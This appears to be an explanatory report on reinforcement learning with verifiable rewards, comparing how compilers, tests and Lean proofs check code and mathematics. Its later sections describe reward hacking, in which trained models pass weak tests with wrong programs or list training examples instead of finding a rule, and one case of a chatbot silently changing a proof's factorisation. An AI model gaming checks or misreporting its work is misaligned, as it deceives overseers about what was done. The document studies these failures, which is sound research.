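# Can general reasoning be verified with a reward signal, as code can?

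## What a reward signal checks, and three meanings of verified reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer and returns a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where a machine can easily check results. Language models have also improved fastest in these fields. But most reasoning happens elsewhere, such as in diagnoses, legal arguments and business plans. Whether a machine could check that reasoning well enough to train on it is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "check" means.

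### How a score changes a model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, called the prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. The model has already learned from a great deal of human text before reinforcement learning starts, so the answers it trains on for a moderately hard question include some right ones and many wrong ones.

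*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing training tasks automatically, describes one round of training with a reward signal. The trainer draws a question, the model writes several candidate solutions, and a verifier (any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output) returns 1 for each solution it accepts and 0 for the rest. That number is the reward signal. The trainer then updates the model's parameters to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

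The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, its model wrote 16 outputs. The training algorithm took each output's reward, subtracted the group's average, and divided by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that output. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common. During training, DeepSeek's first model, R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6% of problems at one attempt to solving 77.9% on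 AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate before or during this stage.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

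Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of training; it is zero when the two agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, a policy can reach high scores in ways that ruin it for other uses. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the name RLVR, a lower $\beta$ let the model drift further, and its average score over a broad set of tests typically fell as it drifted. However, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set $\beta$ to zero in their own runs.

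RLVR and preference training share this formula and differ in $r$. In preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its prediction for the whole response is the reward. That second model is the reward model. RLVR puts a program in its place. For a mathematics problem the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, one that somebody already knows to be right:

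$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is equivalent to the reference answer for } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For code, the reward comes from running tests. A reward model can score a reply to any request, including one for a poem, whereas comparison with a reference answer works only when there is one. R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, was weak at writing and open-domain questions, so DeepSeek trained R1 with rules on mathematics, code and logic and with reward models on general requests. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

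### When a verifier errs

If a question's reference answer is 1/2 and a program compares answers to it character by character, the program will reject the correct output "0.5", which is a false negative. A more lenient program that accepts any output containing "1/2" will pass a solution that mentions 1/2 halfway through but concludes with 1/3, which is a false positive.

A verifier is sound if it accepts no wrong answers and complete if it accepts every right one. On this question, the strict program is sound but incomplete. The lenient program is neither, because it accepts at least one wrong answer and still rejects "0.5", which is correct. A verifier needs some of both properties to be useful, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

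The terms "sound" and "complete" come from logic, where a proof system is sound if every provable sentence is true and complete if every true sentence has a proof. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to reasoning in ordinary language. It allows partial completeness (a verifier might accept 90% of the correct solutions) but requires strict soundness on most problems, because a model that learns its third step was wrong will change the step and keep trying until something passes. The solutions from this search no longer resemble those used to measure the verifier's accuracy, so a low average error rate on typical solutions does not guarantee a low error rate on these.

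Random errors do less harm. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong outputs with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, regardless of what the output looks like. According to Gupta and Joshi, the learning signal is then multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, 70% of the signal remains, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If the factor is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

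### Checking against solving

RLVR is attractive because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The AI researcher Jason Wei collects examples in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, since the obvious way to check it is to add the numbers again. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

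Computer scientists can describe precisely a case in which a solution is easier to check than to find. Balcan and colleagues use a puzzle in which a set of true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions and exactly one assignment works. A program can check a proposed assignment by confirming that every variable has one value and that each condition holds. No known method for finding the assignment stays fast as the puzzle grows, and none exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. Checking is quick here because the puzzle belongs to a class of problems defined by having solutions that are quick to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing a solution. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that the product has exactly two prime factors is very hard for someone who receives only the product. It becomes easy if the two primes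 are supplied as well.

How hard an answer is to check depends on what the checker already has. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key for a mathematics competition, or a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise, in advance. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, adds that without the key, checking a bare competition answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. A written-out solution gives the checker more information. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as verifiers and found that, relative to how well they solved problems, they were good at checking solutions to AIME problems and school word problems, as they were with sudoku. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the searches and other tool calls models made during web research, and found that on most tasks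 confirming an answer took less work than finding it, especially as the tasks got harder.

Kim distinguishes a single problem that comes with its own check, such as a program with tests, from a set of training problems with an answer key. In the first case, a system can generate candidates until one passes, so the solution it delivers has passed the check. RLVR normally falls into the second case. The answer key is available during training but not when a user asks something new, so no verifier checks the answer the user gets.

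Even when a whole solution is easy to check, a single step may not be. Suppose a verifier accepted a step only if it lay on the one path to the right answer. Balcan and colleagues observe that anyone with such a verifier could solve the problem by trying every possible first step until one was accepted, then every possible second step, and so on. When there are few possible steps to try, judging steps this way must therefore be about as hard as solving the problem. The argument doesn't apply to a verifier that only checks whether each step is valid, and so accepts valid steps that lead to dead ends.

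### Verifier's law

From the asymmetry Wei draws what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable he means five things:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. A machine can check many solutions at the same time.
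4. The outcome of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem, where a plain pass or fail could not.

This is plausible because a fast check that runs in parallel allows more attempts per day, and a low-noise check makes each attempt more informative. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches nearly the same list by different reasoning. He argues that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each.

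Still, the law is an unproven generalisation from experience, and "proportional" isn't meant literally, since neither quantity has a unit. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI systems have now solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, few popular benchmarks contain tasks that are hard to check, and their results are little evidence of how models perform on such tasks. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable tasks, so a defender can always say that a task AI has failed to solve is not solvable.

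Even if the law holds fully, it concerns only how easily a developer can train a model on a task that has a check. Where no check exists, Karpathy writes, ability has to come from generalisation or from weaker means such as imitation. The law does not predict how far generalisation will go. The fourth condition also assumes a lot, because a check can be fast, inexpensive and entirely objective and still measure something other than what its designer cares about.

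### An answer, a chain of reasoning, an ability

"Verified reasoning" could mean that a particular answer is right. Standard RLVR checks only this. The accuracy reward in *DeepSeek-R1* depended only on the final answer, and DeepSeek deliberately did not constrain how the model reached it.

They could also mean that the reasoning behind the answer is sound, in the sense that each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Unsound reasoning can easily produce a correct answer. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes has the right answer and an invalid method, and a program that compares the result with 1/4 awards full marks. In RLVR, the update then raises the probability of the whole output, including the invalid step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call final-answer rewards an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning. They add that such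 rewards are no use for theorem proving, where the goal is the derivation itself and there may be no final answer to compare.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) estimated that 50–69% of correct answers, depending on the model, came with flawed reasoning. It tested three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and classified reasoning as flawed using a chosen cut-off on an automatic score, so the figure should not be applied to the strongest current systems. Conversely, Yin and colleagues found that 1.8% of an untrained base model's answers to a standard set of competition problems had correct reasoning and failed only because of their format.

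Finding a bad step can take mathematical work. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows an olympiad solution containing the false claim that every root of a certain polynomial, apart from 1, has absolute value below 1. In the simplest case the polynomial is $r^2+r-2=(r-1)(r+2)$, which has −2 as a root, so the rest of that part of the argument fails. Comparing final answers would not detect this error. Gupta and Joshi say that whether a right answer with such an error in its derivation counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wanted to reward.

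The title question concerns a broader claim than either of these, that a model reasons better in general. This claim is about the policy's performance across a range of tasks that nobody has listed and that keeps growing, but a verifier receives only one prompt and one output. Even with a sound verifier, a pass is a single observation about that range, and a thousand passes on similar problems may be weak evidence about performance on dissimilar ones. *Tulu 3* contains a modest example. RLVR raised its 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and produced smaller gains on the other two tests it targeted. The average over all evaluations rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, while scores for general knowledge, truthfulness and safety fell slightly. Some runs improved further on the word problems but tended to do worse elsewhere. All of these results could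 occur even if the verifier judged every answer correctly.

Whether a reward signal can verify general reasoning as it can verify code therefore depends partly on which of these claims a pass on each kind of check supports, and on how else a policy might have passed. The harder question is whether checks on single outputs can ever combine to give good enough evidence of general ability for a system that rewrites itself to decide which changes to keep.

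## How code is checked by compilers, tests and proofs

People who cite code as the model of checkable work usually mean one of three checks. A compiler checks the form of a program, a test suite runs it on chosen inputs, and a proof checker confirms a proof about its behaviour on every input. The term "compiler-verified" does not distinguish between these checks and implies a much stronger guarantee than a compiler gives. A function that should sort a list of whole numbers into ascending order shows how much each check can miss.

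### Compilers and types

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. It first parses the text, which fails if a bracket is missing, and looks up every name that the program uses. In languages such as Java, Rust and Haskell it also checks types. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of whole numbers. The programmer declares that the sorting function takes a list of whole numbers and returns another:

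$$\mathrm{sort} : \mathrm{List\ Int} \to \mathrm{List\ Int}$$

The type checker works out the type of each expression in the function from the types of its parts and compares the result with this declaration. For example, it rejects a version that returns a single number.

This guarantee holds for every input and doesn't require running the program. But a function that ignores its input and returns the empty list also compiles, because the empty list is a list of whole numbers. So does a function that returns its input unchanged, or one that sorts in descending order. The compiler checks the program against the declared types, and neither specifies ascending order. A policy rewarded only for compiling could get full reward by always writing the function that returns the empty list.

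Types can carry more information than this. In some languages a programmer can define the type of lists in ascending order, and the function then compiles only if it includes evidence that it returns such a list. Hardly any everyday software uses such types. Python, the language of the SWE-bench Verified tasks discussed below, checks even less than Java. A Python program that adds a number to a piece of text starts normally and fails only when it reaches that line.

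### Tests

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. For example, a sorting function given [3, 1, 2] should return [1, 2, 3]. A function that always returns an empty list fails this test, although an ordinary compiler accepts it.

A passed test is evidence about only one input. There are about $2\times10^{96}$ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, and a test suite for a sorting function might contain a few dozen of them. A function that sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers passes every test whose list has no repeats. A function that stores the right answers for the tested lists and returns an empty list for everything else passes the whole suite.

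Programmers can test a sorting function on millions of randomly generated lists. Nobody has written out the expected outputs, so each test has to check some property of the result, and the obvious one is that the output is in order. A function that always returns an empty list passes this check however many lists are tried, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts people by age but doesn't specify how to order people of the same age. If Ana and Ben are both 30 and the test's expected output lists Ana first, a correct program that puts Ben first will fail.

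RLVR for code normally rewards passing tests, so people who compare another field with code are usually comparing it with testing, not proof. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, calls tests a proxy for what the user intended, and adds that people often can't state their full intention until they see a program that violates it. The team makes training tasks from public software projects. It takes a finished change, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This shows that the tests are right about two programs, but a policy in training will write thousands of others. In tasks of this kind, the team found instructions only a few words long, tests of unrelated features, and tests that required a typo in the output.

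Small choices in a checker's design can determine whether it accepts wrong programs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote a deliberately careless checker that ran only the visible tests and counted printed text as the function's result. It accepted all 16 wrong programs in a set of 20. A stricter checker that also ran hidden tests and checked the function's return value rejected those 16 and accepted the 4 correct ones. Ray planted the faults, so the experiment shows how such errors arise but not how often.

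### How good real test suites are

The best evidence on frequency comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that draw their tasks from the history of real software projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. It doesn't see the tests, some of which fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that looked fair.

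OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not share. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct patch with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the task description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.

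OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and tasks with unfair tests are more likely to be selected this way. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. The Qwen Team also found, in its own data, a much larger share of poor tasks among those its model never solved. A trainer who assumes that tasks a model keeps failing are merely hard will therefore use attempts on tasks where a correct answer earns no reward.

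OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher examined the flagged tasks more closely and judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, with five engineers to a task, the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which is between the two results. The true figure could be higher, since neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed. Many of the faults again made tests reject correct work, but some tests let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers judged that passing incomplete repairs was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents judged that it was in 4.1%.

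*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) is mainly about false positives like these. Rajan had a language model look for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference repair, and confirmed each difference by running both. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8% with the same tests, so the rate depends on how thorough the search is. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, and the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on a case described in the bug report.

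Rajan tried to strengthen weak tests on 11 tasks by having a model write more. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference repair, for reasons such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. Training against these tests would penalize correct code. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) did little to help. In one version of the experiment, it rated 7 of 8 weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The exact percentages are weak evidence because the sample is very small and the experiment used only one family of models.

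Running the tests on a reference repair reveals any that wrongly reject it. But new problems don't have a reference repair, and this check misses tests that are too weak to reject wrong repairs. Rajan reports that SWE-bench Pro's maintainers repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. In the repaired version, Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

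Rajan studied how often weak tests reward wrong programs by examining 873 solutions that a coding model had trained on. All had passed their tests, and all differed in wording from the reference repair. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong repairs. One of these loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. No person checked the reviewer's verdicts. Still, on this evidence, a solution that passes its tests is usually a working repair. That is enough for training to make progress, but it is well short of what "verified" suggests.

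### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every input, provided that somebody has written a specification, a precise statement of what the function should do. If the input list is $x$ and the output list is $y$, sorting takes two conditions:

$$\text{order:}\quad y_i\le y_j \ \text{ whenever } i<j$$

$$\text{same elements:}\quad \#\{i: y_i=v\}=\#\{i: x_i=v\}\ \text{ for every number } v$$

The second condition means that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input.

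Insertion sort, a common sorting method, builds an ordered list by taking the numbers one at a time and putting each in its place. A proof that it works needs two facts: inserting a number at the right place in an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and the insertion adds that number and changes nothing else. The empty list is in order, so the list stays in order after each insertion, however many there are. The proof therefore covers infinitely many inputs, more than any test suite could check.

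Suppose the programmer wrote down only the order condition. The empty-list function meets it, and the proof takes one line. A proof checker will correctly accept that proof, because the theorem is true. The function fails only when the programmer adds the condition on elements, which is also easy to get wrong. "The output has the same elements as the input" could mean only that every number in either list appears somewhere in the other, in which case [1, 3] would be an acceptable result for [3, 1, 3]. Requiring each number to appear equally often in both lists rules this out.

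| What the function does | Compiles | Passes tests on [2, 1] and [3, 1, 2] | Meets the order condition | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the empty list | yes | no | yes | no |
| Returns its input unchanged | yes | no | no | no |
| Sorts but drops repeats | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stores the two tested answers, otherwise returns the empty list | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tries every arrangement until one is in order | yes | yes | yes | yes |

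Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each list of whole numbers, so a function with a valid proof cannot return a wrong list. It can still be too slow to be useful, because the specification does not cover speed. The function in the last row may have to try $2.4\times10^{18}$ arrangements of a list of 20 different numbers.

Proving that a program meets its specification still leaves people to check that the specification is right. This is much easier than checking the program when the specification is far shorter and easier to read, as it often is for sorting, encryption or file storage. Nobody has such a short specification for a payroll system or a web page. If a programmer forgets to include a requirement in the specification for one of these, the program can still fail to meet that requirement even though the proof is valid.

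### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a machine that could check any program against any exact specification. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

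No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any given program $P$ eventually stops. We could write a new program that runs $P$, ignores the result, and then sorts its input properly. The new program would sort correctly exactly when $P$ stops, so checking it would reveal whether $P$ stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

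Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular sorting function works. It also allows a checker that answers correctly for many programs and gives no answer for the rest, or one that never accepts a bad program but rejects some good ones, as type checkers do. The Qwen Team cites the theorem in support of its view that a perfect verifier is unrealistic. That holds for a verifier that must judge any program unaided, but a trainer can require the policy to submit a proof with its program. The checker then only has to follow the proof, and the theorem doesn't apply. Writing a specification that captures the user's intention is still hard, but the theorem doesn't address that problem.

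### Mathematics in Lean

Mathematics suits proof checking better than software does, because mathematicians already state their claims precisely and agree on what counts as a proof. Many of them now use Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how someone found it or how many false starts a language model made first.

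A finished Lean proof must not contain `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof, or add assumptions of its own. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten mathematical results OpenAI published in August 2026 came with Lean proofs containing no `sorry`. The kernel must also check the proof. Rajan found a benchmark task that accepted a Lean proof even though custom code had switched off the kernel's check.

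With these precautions, Lean is about as close to a sound verifier as anyone has built. It checks the steps as well as the conclusion, so it would reject an argument that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, even though the answer is correct. But it is incomplete, because it also rejects every correct argument that isn't spelled out in full.

Until recently, experts took years to spell out a proof this way. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November the company had cut the time to 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math also used Lean to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. It says that it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and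 correctable.

To trust such a result, someone has to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, not 13 million lines. The kernel can't check whether the statement and definitions mean what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about exponents greater than 2. If a careless translator assumed that the exponent was both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since no number meets the assumption and there is nothing left to show. This is the same problem as with the empty-list function. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. In its natural numbers, which start at zero, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Quanta Magazine mentions a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to have translated 26 textbooks and turned out to be full of errors.

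### A correct theorem with the wrong written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the Lean proof, not the article that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school exercise that asks for a proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a proof that relied on the wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Somebody who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

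The paper's main case is far larger. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and published an article and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two don't match. At one point the article controls the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another, while the closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$ and reaches its bound by summing a different series. Elsewhere both the estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is right, and they don't claim that the article is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

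Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program stops, because prose can be ambiguous. Like Rice's theorem, this concerns a method that would work in every case, so a careful mathematician can still translate a particular article, or at least compare it with the code. In RLVR, a reward from Lean depends only on the formal proof, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation the policy also writes for human readers is correct.

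### The 722 manuscripts

A much larger test began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third had Lean proofs at publication, whereas Techno-Science reports Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. The two may be counting different things. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formal proofs.

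On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A proof assistant's kernel catches sign errors that break an argument, which a person may miss after reading many dense papers in a week.

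Independent checking has been slow since then. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that Lean has not checked. The low withdrawal rate, three out of 722, is not an error rate, because by late November mathematicians had had the papers for less than two months, and some found the writing close to unreadable.

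One of the best-known claims in the release is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The proof was still unchecked at the end of November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the proof simplifies, doubted whether anyone understood it.

For a claim made in November, the Lean proof came first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and published it in Lean. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), experts were still assessing it in late November, though some Lean users had declared full confidence. 72news.ru cites another newspaper's report that researchers had already verified it. Anyone can compare the new theorem with a formal statement of the hypothesis that has been in Lean's mathematical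 library for years, written by people who had no proof to fit it to. Readers of the October manuscripts mostly have no such statement to check against.

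## How a model passes a check without doing the task

A weak test suite does more damage in training than in ordinary use, where it lets a bug through now and then. When a wrong program passes during training, the reward makes the model more likely to produce it again, so it passes more often and is reinforced further. This can happen without any intention to cheat, as long as the model sometimes produces an exploit, meaning an output that passes without doing the task.

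### A definition and a law

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what training uses. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

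$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi).$$

Suppose one policy solves 60% of a set of programming tasks and fails the rest. Another solves 20%, and for another 70% it writes wrong programs that pass the tests. The first policy gets an average reward of 0.6 and the second gets 0.9, so training favors the second, although it solves a third as many tasks.

Practically every imperfect verifier is hackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. But the theorem only establishes that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it. The results of the experiments below conflict mostly over when training finds such a change.

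Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is an older and looser version of the same idea. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) quotes its usual wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For instance, Rajan's evidence that most solutions that pass their tests are working repairs comes from one model at one time. Training against the same tests changes which programs the model writes, so passing may no longer mean that a program is probably right.

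### What a pass-or-fail reward does to an exploit

The penalised objective from the first section makes it possible to calculate how much an exploit gains. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equals the same constant $\lambda$:

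$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta=\lambda.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

When the reward is 1 or 0, every passing output is weighted by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and every failing output by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of a passing output relative to a failing one rises about 22,000-fold. But if a real solution and an exploit both pass, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call RLVR at this optimum a filter because it increases the total probability of accepted outputs without changing their relative proportions.

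The practical effect depends on how common honest solutions were initially. In both of the table's tasks, the policy starts with a 1% chance of producing an exploit, again with $\beta=0.1$.

| | Honest solutions | Exploits | Failures | Exploits among passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, before training | 20% | 1% | 79% | 4.8% |
| Easier task, after training | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.02% | 4.8% |
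| Harder task, before training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| Harder task, after training | 9.1% | 90.5% | 0.4% | 90.9% |

The trained policy passes more than 99% of the time on both tasks, so both look like successes to a trainer who watches only the reward. But about 5% of the passes are exploits on the easier task, compared with about 91% on the harder one. The calculation therefore predicts more gaming on harder tasks, provided an exploit is about as likely on a hard task as on an easy one.

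It also predicts that training never makes honest solutions rarer, because only failing outputs lose probability. Even on the harder task, honest solutions rise from 0.1% to 9.1%.

Averages over many tasks can mislead. Across the two tasks combined, exploits rise from 9% of passing outputs before training to 48% afterwards, although the proportion on each task hasn't changed. The combined figure rises because the harder task had hardly any passes before training and now supplies half of them. Li and colleagues raise this problem with the pooled rates in earlier studies, and instead calculate the proportion for each prompt separately.

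### What the calculation leaves out

Real training often has no KL penalty, and it stops long before reaching an optimum. The policy also learns only from outputs it produces. If it writes 16 outputs for a question, an exploit with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of these groups, while one with a probability of one in a billion will probably never appear. But an agent that can run the tests and revise its answer may search for an exploit within a single attempt, so its chance of finding one can be much higher than the chance that its first guess is an exploit.

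Without the penalty, the ratio between two passing outputs can drift. For a policy that learns each prompt separately, Li and colleagues give the rate under plain gradient ascent as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\;\propto\;\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)\,(1-V),$$

where $V$ is the pass rate on that prompt. The more probable output pulls further ahead until almost everything passes. This could favour exploits even where honest solutions are more common overall. Honest solutions to a programming task may take a thousand different forms, each of them improbable, while the exploit may be one short stock phrase.

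The calculation treats each prompt separately, which is its most serious omission. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward earned on one task changes its outputs on the others. A policy could learn an exploit on hard tasks and carry it over to easy ones it used to solve, or it could lose the exploit because the checks on most tasks reject it.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

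*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies an exploit that involves no tampering. Each of its tasks describes some trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier applies the answer to the trains in the task and checks that each gets the right label. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes, although it contains no rule and is useless for any new train.

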